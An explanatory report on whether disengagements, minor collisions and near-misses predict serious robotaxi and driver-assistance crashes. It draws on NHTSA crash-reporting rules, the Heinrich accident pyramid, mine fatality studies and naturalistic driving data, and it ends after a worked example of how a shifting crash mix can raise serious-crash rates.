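# Do disengagements and minor collisions predict serious robotaxi and driver-assistance crashes?

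## How automated-driving events are defined, reported and graded by severity

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo runs a robotaxi service in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road, are far more common and are used in millions of privately owned cars. Both technologies are regularly involved in small incidents, such as a human taking over, a car running a stop sign, or another driver bumping a robotaxi from behind at walking pace. Crashes that kill or seriously injure people are much rarer, and engineers and regulators want to know whether the small incidents can predict them.

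People assessing automated driving look to small incidents because serious crashes are too rare to wait for. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's yearly count, *Fatality Facts 2024*, lists 39,254 deaths in US motor-vehicle crashes in 2024. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is one death for roughly every 80 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. At the national average rate, that distance would bring about three deaths, and chance alone could easily make it one or six. Even the figure of three is rough, because the national rate also covers freeways and country roads, where robotaxis have driven little. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical test on deaths alone, and a company with a few million miles can learn almost nothing from its count of fatal crashes.

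US regulators are writing rules that depend on whether disengagements and minor collisions predict serious crashes. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The White House budget office (OMB) lists a planned rule under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, would choose metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes".

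### Who has to prevent the crash

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human must stay alert. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples. At Level 3, which is very rare, the human may stop supervising in specified conditions but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human supervision in specified conditions, and a Level 5 system, which does not exist yet, would need none under any conditions. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems, or ADS.

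In a driverless robotaxi, the ADS has to prevent crashes. Waymo's cars can request information about a confusing scene from a remote human agent, but no operator is on board to take over. A supervised test vehicle runs similar software with an operator on board, who has a chance to correct a software error before it causes a collision. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) still classes such a prototype as an ADS, because its developers intend the mature version to drive without supervision. In a Level 2 car, an ordinary driver remains responsible for preventing crashes, and IIHS warns that supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

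The same error therefore produces different records in different vehicles. If the software fails to register a stopped truck, the operator of the test vehicle brakes and the company logs a takeover. The robotaxi may collide with the truck. The owner of the Level 2 car brakes and drives on, and in most cases no regulator learns of the error. A clean crash record for a supervised fleet reflects the performance of both the software and the people supervising it.

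### The ladder of severity

The least severe event is a disengagement, in which automated driving ends because a failure is detected or a human takes over for safety. California has long required companies that test on its roads to report these. Traffic violations and near-misses rank about as low, because they involve no contact. Contact of any kind ranks next, from a scraped bumper upward. A police-reportable crash is one that a driver would normally report to the police, typically because someone is hurt or the damage passes a state threshold. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged only 22% of them likely to be police-reportable.

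Airbag deployment and injury rank higher, but neither is always more severe than the other. Airbags deploy in response to forces on the vehicle, while an injury can be a sore neck after a light bump or a cyclist's broken leg in a crash that triggered no airbag. Waymo vehicles have been in more than twice as many injury crashes as airbag crashes.

The most severe crashes are those that kill or seriously injure someone. US police grade each person's injuries on the KABCO scale: K for killed, A for a disabling injury, B for an evident but lesser injury, C for a possible injury and O for none. Waymo counts a crash as "serious injury or worse" when the police report lists a K or an A for anyone involved. The A grade is an imprecise measure of serious injury. Officers without medical training assign the grades, usually without a hands-on examination, and states define an A injury differently (Blincoe,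 Miller and colleagues, 2023, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*).

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and universities, cautions that the factors behind low-severity crashes need not be common in severe ones. A serious crash therefore can't be assumed to be a minor one with more force. The checklist recommends that anyone who extrapolates from minor crashes to severe ones show how the analysis accounted for the difference.

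### Delta-V and incidents per million miles

Delta-V is the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision. If a car rolls at 10 mph into a stationary car of equal mass and the two move off together, each has a Delta-V of 5 mph. If the striking vehicle were heavier, the struck car's Delta-V would be higher. Delta-V is among the best predictors of injury in collisions between vehicles, and it allows finer grading than "minor" or "moderate". In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported to NHTSA and for which it calculates Delta-V, neither vehicle's Delta-V reached 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches.

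The 41% is a share of reported crashes, so a rule that excludes scrapes from the record would lower it even if the driving stayed the same. It also leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. That exclusion makes sense because a two-tonne car barely slows when it hits a pedestrian, so its Delta-V is almost no guide to the harm.

Rates come in incidents per million miles (IPMM), the number of vehicles involved in a given kind of crash for each million miles driven:

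IPMM = vehicles involved × 1,000,000 ÷ miles driven

Waymo's rate for crashes with any reported injury is 0.67 crashed vehicles per million miles, or roughly 180 vehicles over its 271.3 million miles. This rate should be compared with a human rate that also counts vehicles, not crashes. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which gives 0.5 crashes per 100 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the company records one crashed vehicle in 100 miles, because it doesn't count the other car's mileage. Comparing that with 0.5 would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, when its rate is the same as theirs. In national data for 2022, the human rate is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

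### What companies must report

Most public knowledge of these crashes comes from the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. It binds the manufacturers and operators it names, currently 106 of them, and not individual car owners. The version now in force sets these triggers:

| | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| System in use | At any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end | Same |
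| Report within five days of notice | Death; anyone taken to hospital for treatment; a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck; an airbag deployment; a vehicle towed away | Same, except that a tow-away alone does not count |
| Report by the 15th of the following month | Damage likely to exceed $1,000; or cheaper damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | Nothing |

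NHTSA defines reportable crashes broadly. It counts a vehicle as involved if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, even if the vehicle touched nothing. A crash also counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, which covers cases where the system hands back control just before impact. Companies must report an alleged crash even if they have not yet verified the facts.

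Until 2025, the ADS threshold was even lower, because the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report an ADS crash with any property damage. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and this version added a five-day deadline for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, abolished the one-day deadline, made the least severe reports monthly and introduced the $1,000 threshold. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the amended version no longer required some earlier reporting and did little about companies that underreport.

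The exemption is narrower than the dollar figure suggests. A crash in which a robotaxi scrapes a post must still be reported, whatever the repair cost, because no other vehicle was involved. The crashes that no longer need reporting are mostly light bumps from other drivers, often into a stationary robotaxi. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA says that after thousands of reports it believes minor "fender benders" are less likely to give it anything to act on. It also concedes that automation can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary. For example, a car might brake for no reason and be hit from behind. That crash may now go unrecorded if the damage is small and nobody goes to hospital. Counts of minor collisions from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

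NHTSA received 14 comments during its 2026 review of the order, several asking for more data, but left the order unchanged. It declined to require reports of near-misses, and it declined to require mileage, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce scorecards. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports and 3,700 Level 2 reports a year, and it plans a separate rule to make the order a permanent regulation.

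Missing mileage data is the biggest obstacle to any forecast. Ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten in 10 million, but nobody outside the company can tell the two records apart without the mileage. The miles would also need to be split by whether a human was supervising. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but IIHS found that the other companies do not, so it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. This method can reveal an unusual pattern of failure, but it cannot show how often a fleet crashes.

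Level 2 records also depend on whether the manufacturer learns of a crash. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and their sensors, but a carmaker may learn of a crash only if the customer complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good remote data from its cars may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them. The order's Level 2 counts are therefore a poor basis for ranking brands.

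### What human records leave out

The usual yardstick for a robotaxi is the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and it normally comes from police reports. Many minor crashes never reach the police. Drivers settle privately or fear a higher insurance premium, and officers may decline to file a report when damage falls below the local threshold, which in 2019 ranged from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Blincoe and colleagues estimated the losses for that year:

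| Crash type | In police reports | Missing from them | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 4,390,169 | 6,503,550 | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2,223,724 | 1,042,663 | 31.9% |
| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 0% |

More severe crashes are less likely to go unreported, so police records distort the ratio of minor to fatal crashes as well as the totals. Those records show about 131 damage-only crashes for every fatal one, but adding unreported crashes raises the figure to 324. Robotaxi records include scrapes that even the higher figure may miss, so applying the police ratio to a robotaxi's minor contacts would predict far too many deaths.

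The 59.7% estimate is less certain than its decimal place implies. It uses rates from an earlier study, which drew on insurance records and a household survey from 2009 and 2010. The survey alone implied that about 36% of vehicles in damage-only crashes went unreported, and adding the insurance data raised the estimate. The rate probably also varies by crash type. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates that 77% of passenger vehicles in damage-only rear-end collisions go unreported. The damage in these collisions is often a marked bumper that the owner ignores.

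Robotaxi companies, unlike human drivers, tend to report even slight contacts. They risk federal penalties if they fail to report, their sensors register minor contacts, and IIHS notes that those sensors are expensive enough for a light knock to exceed a $1,000 damage threshold. Researchers can reduce the mismatch by excluding the kinds of events that only one side records. Scanlon and colleagues suggest keeping only crashes with an airbag deployment, or those above a set Delta-V, such as the 5 mph at which standard event recorders in cars must save data. Where neither measure is available, a researcher can read each narrative and judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, as IIHS did. Airbag deployment is the cleanest of these filters because it doesn't depend on a driver's willingness to report, but some human airbag crashes still go unreported. Nobody has estimated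 how many, and Waymo doesn't correct for them.

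## The accident pyramid and the evidence on serious injuries at work

The claim that minor events predict serious ones comes from industrial safety. H. W. Heinrich, a safety engineer in the American insurance industry, set it out in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of every 330 accidents that could have hurt someone, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle or pyramid, and Hollnagel (2015) dates the first version to 1929.

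Frank Bird later repeated the exercise on a larger scale for the Insurance Company of North America. Wright (2002) recounts in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious or disabling injury, Bird's pyramid has ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Bird concluded that companies were foolish to spend all their effort on the few events that ended in serious injury. Skiba used West German records to arrive at a ratio of about 70,000 near-accidents for each death. These ratios are incompatible, which Wright thinks is natural because every kind of work has its own mix of hazards. Railway maintenance workers, for example, tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident.

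The top category of Heinrich's pyramid, "major" injuries, is also less severe than many people assume. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out that Heinrich counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner. A "minor" injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. Most of the major injuries were neither fractures nor deaths. On the severity scale for automated-vehicle crashes, they would be closer to ordinary injury crashes than to crashes with a K or A injury, so the 300:29:1 ratio cannot give an expected number of deaths.

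Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because Manuele and others have looked for his original data without success. Heinrich's description of the data also changed between editions without explanation. In the 1931 edition, all 330 accidents have the same cause. In the second edition they are only similar, and in the third they also involve the same person. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Read literally, the ratio would give that worker a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. For the ratio to hold, more than 4,500 of them would have to be accidents without injury, and Manuele doubts that anyone kept files on so many.

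### Frequency, forecasting and shared causes

Safety managers use the pyramid to support three different claims. The first is that minor events are more common than serious ones. The second is that a workplace with more minor events is more likely to have a serious one later. The third is that minor and serious events have the same causes, so a company that prevents the minor events will prevent the serious ones too.

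The claim about frequency is uncontroversial, but the other two do not follow from it. Wright illustrates this with collisions at railway level crossings. The number of collisions depends on how often cars and trains meet there and how often something goes wrong, such as a driver trying to beat the train. The harm depends on the speed of the vehicles, the weight of the train and the number of passengers. Counting collisions by severity therefore does not explain why the drivers were on the track.

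Minor injury counts can be used to forecast deaths even when the two have different causes. A mine with 1,000 workers will have more bruised hands and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if the hazards that bruise hands never kill anyone.

Heinrich separately sorted about 50,000 accidents by cause and reported that the main causes of major, minor and no-injury accidents were the same. But Heinrich allowed only one cause per accident and seems to have assigned them all personally. Wright found no check on whether another coder would have agreed. The fifth edition (1980), with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejected the claim. It cited injury records in which electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but 6% of deaths and permanent total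 disabilities.

### Forecasting deaths at US mines

The strongest evidence for forecasting comes from American mines, which must report certain dangerous events to a federal agency even when nobody gets hurt. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Deaths were rare, and only 574 of the mines, about 2%, had even one fatal year. Their basic model was:

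logit P(death at mine i in year t) = B0 + B1 × (incidents of a given severity at mine i in year t − 1)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a death divided by the probability of no death. Raising e to the power B1 gives an odds ratio, the factor by which each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death the following year. Yorio and Moore ran this model separately for four kinds of incident. They then put all four into one model with the logarithm of hours worked, because bigger mines tend to have both more incidents and more deaths. Hours worked measure a mine's exposure to risk, as miles driven do for a robotaxi fleet.

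| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio, each kind alone | Odds ratio, all kinds plus hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury with medical treatment only | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each kind of incident predicted deaths when considered alone, but much of the effect came from mine size. After adjustment for hours worked, a disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37%, and the two middle categories did not clearly predict deaths. The adjusted figures may be too low, because hours and injuries rise together and the model can attribute some of the effect of injuries to hours. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) treats the unadjusted and adjusted results as upper and lower bounds.

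The results also depended on how Yorio and Moore classified severity. Under the agency's own categories, an injury that needed only medical treatment raised the odds of a death more than one that led to lost working days, the reverse of the order expected in a pyramid. Yorio and Moore then grouped mines by their total lost or restricted days in a year. Compared with mines that had none, the odds of a death the next year were 2.55 times as high for mines with 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times for those with 17 to 100 and 17.34 times for those with more than 100. When the model included hours worked, the ratios fell to 0.95, 1.75 and 2.69, and only the last two were significant. This grouping restored the expected order, but Yorio and Moore chose the cut-off points after trying several on the same data, so the pattern needs testing on other mines.

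Yorio and Moore reject a fixed ratio between severities, but they estimate that about 83 events without injury have the same effect on the odds of a death as one disabling injury. They appear to have divided 663% by 8%. Because odds ratios multiply, their estimates imply about 25 events, or about 16 in the model that includes hours worked.

Yorio and Moore go beyond their data when they conclude that mines can reduce deaths by reducing minor incidents. Their regression compares mines as they were, so it does not show what happens when a mine sets out to eliminate minor incidents. They also did not test whether those incidents shared causes with the deaths.

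The mines' "near misses" were also serious. The agency's list includes explosions, floods, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, but not minor events such as a harmless stumble. About three-quarters of the reported events without injury were falls of rock from the roof or working face, which Yorio and Moore note could easily have killed someone. The predictive value of these events is therefore poor evidence that scrapes and bruises predict deaths.

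Less serious injuries can fail entirely to predict serious accidents when everyday hazards have little to do with the deadly ones. Wright reports that Tinline and a colleague found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and accidental releases at chemical plants in 1993. The safety scientist Andrew Hale found that almost all lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened away from the chemical process, for example on the stairs.

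### Minor injuries fell faster than deaths

Critics of the pyramid mostly dispute the claim that preventing minor injuries will prevent serious ones. Their simplest evidence is that less severe injuries have fallen faster than more severe ones. Krause, in *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention*, reports that nonfatal injuries in US workplaces fell by 51% between 1993 and 2007, while fatal injuries fell by 24%. Manuele found a similar pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003. The number of claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as the number worth less than $2,000, and the number above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much.

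These trends contradict the promise that reducing minor injuries by 20% will reduce major ones by 20%. They don't prove that minor and major injuries have different causes, because deaths fell too. Wright makes this point about older US figures, in which injury frequency fell by 80% over 40 years and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Record-keeping may also explain some of the gap between the two declines, because a minor injury is much easier to reclassify than a death. Krause warns that a fixation on the pyramid can lead companies to classify injuries "creatively".

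Seven multinationals, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BHP Billiton, sponsored a study of the problem by Krause's consultancy, Behavioral Science Technology. The researchers examined 1,028 cases, ranging from near misses to deaths, for their potential to cause a serious injury or fatality (SIF). Krause (2010) reported in the first results, *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, that about 80% of the non-serious injuries had little such potential. In a fuller account, *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, Martin and Black (2015) put the share with SIF potential at 21% on average, ranging from 10% to 36% between companies. A company could therefore prevent most of its minor injuries without preventing any that might have been fatal.

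The 21% figure does not necessarily apply to other industries. The researchers excluded ergonomic injuries, which rarely threaten life, and including them would probably have lowered the figure. They also excluded fires and explosions with multiple deaths, so the study provides little evidence about industrial disasters.

### How coders judge SIF potential

To judge SIF potential, a coder reads an account of the incident and considers whether a death or a life-altering injury would be a reasonable and realistic outcome if the same exposure occurred again. If so, the incident has SIF potential, however slight the actual harm. Krause gives the example of two identical cuts, one from brushing against a desk and one from falling from a height, of which only the second has SIF potential. Martin and Black make the same distinction between a foot broken by stepping on a rock in a car park and a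 foot broken by a forklift. The two injuries look identical in the injury log that US employers must keep.

Deciding what is "realistic" is difficult. The coder must choose which circumstances could have differed, such as where the worker landed, and which to hold fixed, such as the presence of a guard rail. If the coder assumes that every safeguard could have failed at once, almost any incident could have been fatal. Wright found this problem in CIRAS, a confidential reporting scheme for British railway staff. Those who submitted reports rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal, perhaps because they wanted attention or were imagining the worst case. The administrators then tried their own rating scale, but it was unreliable.

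Martin and Black's team used fixed decision rules, and its coders agreed more than 90% of the time. This shows that the coders applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules identify the incidents most likely to precede a death. Testing that would require coding incidents and then following the same workplaces for years. The accounts also ranged from a few sentences to several pages, and a coder with a short account may have to guess at details such as the height of a fall.

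Incidents with the same cause can also differ in SIF potential. Two train drivers may pass a red signal for the same reason, one where the track layout makes a collision impossible and the other where a second train could be crossing. Wright notes that the railway would record only the second incident as potentially serious. Likewise, the same software error could send one robotaxi through a stop sign on an empty street and another into the path of a cyclist. An engineer who discarded the empty-street event would lose evidence about the error.

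### Whether serious accidents have different causes

Martin and Black concluded that serious and minor injuries have different causes, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared 55 cases that had the potential for serious injury or fatality (SIF) with 35 that did not. Failures in "life-saving" rules and programs were behind 42% of the cases with SIF potential and none of the others. But companies write such rules for hazards that can kill, so a breach is almost bound to count as potentially serious. They also built a decision tree that classified cases with 78% accuracy. Since 319 of its 457 cases had SIF potential, labelling every case as having SIF potential would have been 70% accurate.

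Salminen, Saari and colleagues, in *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, avoided this circularity by comparing actual outcomes. They investigated 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal, and found that the fatal ones differed from the others in type and contributing factors. Wright, by contrast, coded the causes of 240 incidents at one British railway company, from near misses to deaths, and found that only three of 21 causal factors differed significantly with severity. Wright calls this "qualified support" for the idea that incidents of different severity have common causes. The 240 incidents could easily be too few to reveal real differences, but the result is plausible for a railway, where a near miss and a fatal crash can begin with the same missed signal.

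Hale's position is compatible with both results. In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* (2001), Hale called the belief that major and minor accidents have common causes "only partly true". In a 2002 version of the paper, Hale argued that the belief rested on careless reasoning and that the limited research did not support it. Hale's advice is to "assume that the causes are different until proven otherwise". Knipling and af Wåhlberg extend this advice to road crashes in *The Heterogeneity Principle*.

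It is sometimes easy to show that minor and serious accidents share a cause. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* repeats Hale's example of an object that falls from a crane and may kill the person below, graze them or miss. But persuading workers to hold the handrail will not prevent an explosion at a chemical plant. Hale therefore proposes a separate pyramid for each accident scenario, in which a departure from normal operation leads to a loss of control and then to harm, unless a barrier or a person interrupts the sequence. A minor event is a precursor of a serious one only if both belong to the same sequence.

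Hale's rule protects companies from false reassurance, but serious accidents are rare, and a company that waits for proof of a shared cause may ignore a real warning. Manuele, a harsh critic of Heinrich, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a high-energy source such as powered mobile equipment, a description that also fits a car in traffic.

### Dangerous sites and dangerous incidents

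The mine results and the critique are compatible because the mine results concern which sites are dangerous, while the critique concerns which incidents are. Moore and colleagues' breakdown of the mine data shows how different the incidents were:

| Type of accident | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
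| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | Not in the top ten | 33.7% | Not in the top ten |

These are types of accident, not root causes, but the mismatch is too large for most minor injuries to be milder versions of the fatal accidents. Minor incidents can still predict deaths because poor maintenance, training or supervision makes many hazards worse at once. Krause rejects the pyramid as a guide to prevention but accepts this point, arguing that a workplace with frequent minor injuries has problems that will eventually cause severe injuries.

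Suppose two mines are the same size. The well-run mine has 10 hand injuries a year and a 0.5% chance of a fatal truck accident. The badly run mine has 20 hand injuries and a 1% chance. Hand injuries correctly identify the more dangerous mine, although they have nothing to do with trucks. If the badly run mine then buys better gloves, its hand injuries might fall to 5. It would now look like the safer mine, although its chance of a fatal truck accident would still be 1%.

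Forecasting from site-level counts is harder for robotaxis, because there are only a handful of operators and the cars in each fleet run much the same software. Yorio and Moore could compare thousands of separately run mines, but there are too few robotaxi fleets to estimate in the same way how much each additional minor collision raises the odds of a death. Analysts therefore have to rely more on Hale's approach of examining individual minor events to see whether the same failure could plausibly kill someone.

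## What near-misses predict in ordinary traffic, and the statistics of the forecast

Human drivers offer a better test of forecasting than robotaxi fleets because there are many of them and they drive differently from one another. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Virginia Tech researchers fitted 100 cars around Washington, D.C., with cameras, radar and motion sensors and recorded about a year of everyday driving. The recordings captured 69 crashes in full and 761 near-crashes. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, even a tyre strike. A near-crash was a situation that somebody escaped only by braking, steering or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits.

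In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) asked whether researchers could use near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes. They required that the two have the same or similar causes, as the accident pyramid assumes, and that their numbers rise and fall together.

In a regression across 234 drivers, a driver's expected number of crashes rose by 23% with each additional near-crash. The model predicts about 0.1 crashes for a driver with no near-crashes and about 0.8 for a driver with ten. But it doesn't account for miles driven, and more than half of the people in the study were relatives and friends who only occasionally borrowed the cars. As with the mines, part of the correlation probably reflects exposure, since people who drove more had more chances to have both crashes and near-crashes.

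The ratio of crashes to near-crashes also varied with conditions. There were 17 crashes for every 100 near-crashes in free-flowing traffic but only 4 in denser, stable traffic, perhaps because drivers pay more attention when other cars are close. The ratio varied even more with the triggering event. Coming up behind a slower car that held a constant speed led to 155 near-crashes and no crashes, while losing control at excessive speed led to two near-crashes and five crashes. A driver who came up behind slower cars in this way half as often would have far fewer near-crashes but almost the same risk of crashing.

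Guo and colleagues could not test causes directly, so they compared the factors present before each event. Every factor they found before crashes also appeared before some near-crashes. Adding near-crashes to the data made the risk estimates more precise but understated the danger of every hazard they tested. Using crashes alone, they estimated that drowsiness raised the odds of a crash by a factor of 7.1 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 12.9). With near-crashes included, the factor was 4.3 (3.5 to 5.4).

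Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in how drivers reacted. The driver did nothing to avoid the collision in 34% of crashes and 5% of near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver failed to react in nine of the 14 crashes and none of the 377 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues don't count this as a difference in cause, because the reaction comes at the end of the sequence and they were studying what started it.

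That reasoning is harder to accept for automated driving, where a failure to detect an obstacle and react may be the fault engineers are looking for. A near-crash, by definition, requires somebody to take evasive action. If the software does not detect a stopped truck and nobody else intervenes, the car crashes without a near-crash first. A record of near-crashes therefore over-represents the dangers that the software avoids at the last moment.

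### Near-crashes resemble some crashes more than others

Knipling and af Wåhlberg reject near-crashes as surrogates for crashes. They compared how often each type of conflict, such as one with a vehicle ahead, occurred among the study's crashes and near-crashes. The crash and near-crash profiles correlated at only +0.44, while the profiles of near-crashes and milder incidents correlated at +0.96. Single-vehicle events, including collisions with objects and parked cars, made up 54% of the crashes but 8% of the near-crashes.

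Single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes tend to have different causes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite a national crash investigation that sorted drivers' failures into categories such as falling asleep, not looking properly and going too fast. The frequencies of these failures in the two types of crash had a correlation of −0.35, so failures common in one type tended to be less common in the other.

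However, most of the study's 69 crashes were trivial. The police recorded only 12 of them, and only five involved an injury or an airbag. Separating those 12 from the rest changes the comparison:

| Type of conflict | Near-crashes (761) | Crashes not reported to police (57) | Police-reported crashes (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle, object or parked car | 8% | 61% | 17% |
| Vehicle ahead or behind | 59% | 33% | 67% |
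| Other | 33% | 5% | 17% |

The police-reported crashes look more like the near-crashes than like the minor contacts. Twelve crashes are too few to prove much, but the later and much larger SHRP 2 study shows a similar split. According to IIHS figures that Knipling and af Wåhlberg quote, rear-end collisions were 54% of the 98 most severe crashes in SHRP 2 and 12% of the 597 minor contacts. Road departures were 12% of the severe crashes and 64% of the minor ones. A hard-braking near-miss at speed may therefore be a better guide to an injury crash than a scraped wheel.

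The mix changes again among fatal crashes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3% of crashes without injury, 8% of injury crashes and 15% of fatal ones. In an Australian study, extreme or illegal behaviour featured in 66% of fatal crashes but only 18% of non-fatal ones. The shares of crashes that involve alcohol, speeding or a single vehicle also rise steeply with severity, but the share that involves distraction does not. Someone who used only minor crashes to work out why people die on the roads would underestimate the role of alcohol and speeding.

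Grading near-crashes by severity may help, but *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) notes that this is difficult because a near-crash has no impact to measure. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 by hand and compared them with crashes at four levels of severity. It found that near-crashes are useful for modelling moderate- and high-severity events. Extreme crashes matter most for a forecast of deaths, but the paper concluded that the validity of near-crashes for modelling these needs more work.

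### Hard braking identifies dangerous roads

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent validation that compares roads instead of drivers. It used data from cars running Google's Android Auto to measure how often drivers braked hard on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, then compared these rates with ten years of police-reported crashes, about 1.7 million in all. The model treated expected crashes on a segment as proportional to its traffic, length and years observed, then adjusted for features such as road type, number of lanes and ramps.

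Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile in both states. On a stretch of about 100 metres where two Bay Area freeways exchange traffic, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. That stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Hard braking also reveals risk sooner than crashes do, since 18 times as many segments had a recorded hard-braking event as had a reported crash.

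The relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California, after the adjustments. Both results are statistically significant, as expected with so many segments, but a formula fitted in one state would forecast crashes poorly in the other. The braking data also came from a single recent month, so the comparison can only capture risks that stay much the same for years, such as a badly designed merge. The comparison also counts all police-reported crashes together, so it does not test whether hard braking predicts the serious ones.

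Farah and Azevedo (2017) cite an earlier study of signalised junctions in which the number of traffic conflicts explained 70% to 77% of the variation in crashes. But they caution that it is hard to ensure a stable ratio between crashes and surrogate events such as conflicts.

Even if road segments with more hard braking have more crashes, the same may not be true of drivers or software. Comparisons of road segments average over the people who use them. At a bad merge, careful and careless drivers alike brake harder and crash more often than they would elsewhere. When researchers compare drivers on the same roads, frequent hard braking could mean that a driver follows too closely or fails to notice hazards. If one version of a robotaxi's software braked sharply for plastic bags and another failed to detect some pedestrians, the first would have the worse braking record, but the second would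 be more likely to kill someone.

Evidence about individual drivers is weaker. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Behavior Based Predictive Safety Analytics Pilot Study* found that drivers' scores for traffic violations and sensation-seeking correlated at around 0.2 with their near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with their crashes. Some of that gap may be noise, because most drivers have few or no crashes in any one study. Still, these scores are much less useful for identifying drivers who will crash than for identifying those with many near-misses.

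### When crashes fall and serious crashes rise

The effect of a changing crash mix follows from simple arithmetic. Each type of crash has its own rate and its own probability of being serious, so:

serious-crash rate = (rate of type 1 × probability that type 1 is serious) + (rate of type 2 × probability that type 2 is serious) + …

A hypothetical fleet has two types of crash. Type A, perhaps a bump in slow traffic, happens 10 times per million miles and is serious 0.1% of the time. Type B, perhaps a collision at speed in a junction, happens 0.2 times per million miles and is serious 10% of the time. A software change then halves the rate of type A and doubles the rate of type B.

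| | Crashes per million miles, before | After | Serious crashes per million miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Type B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | 10.2 | 5.4 | 0.03 | 0.045 |

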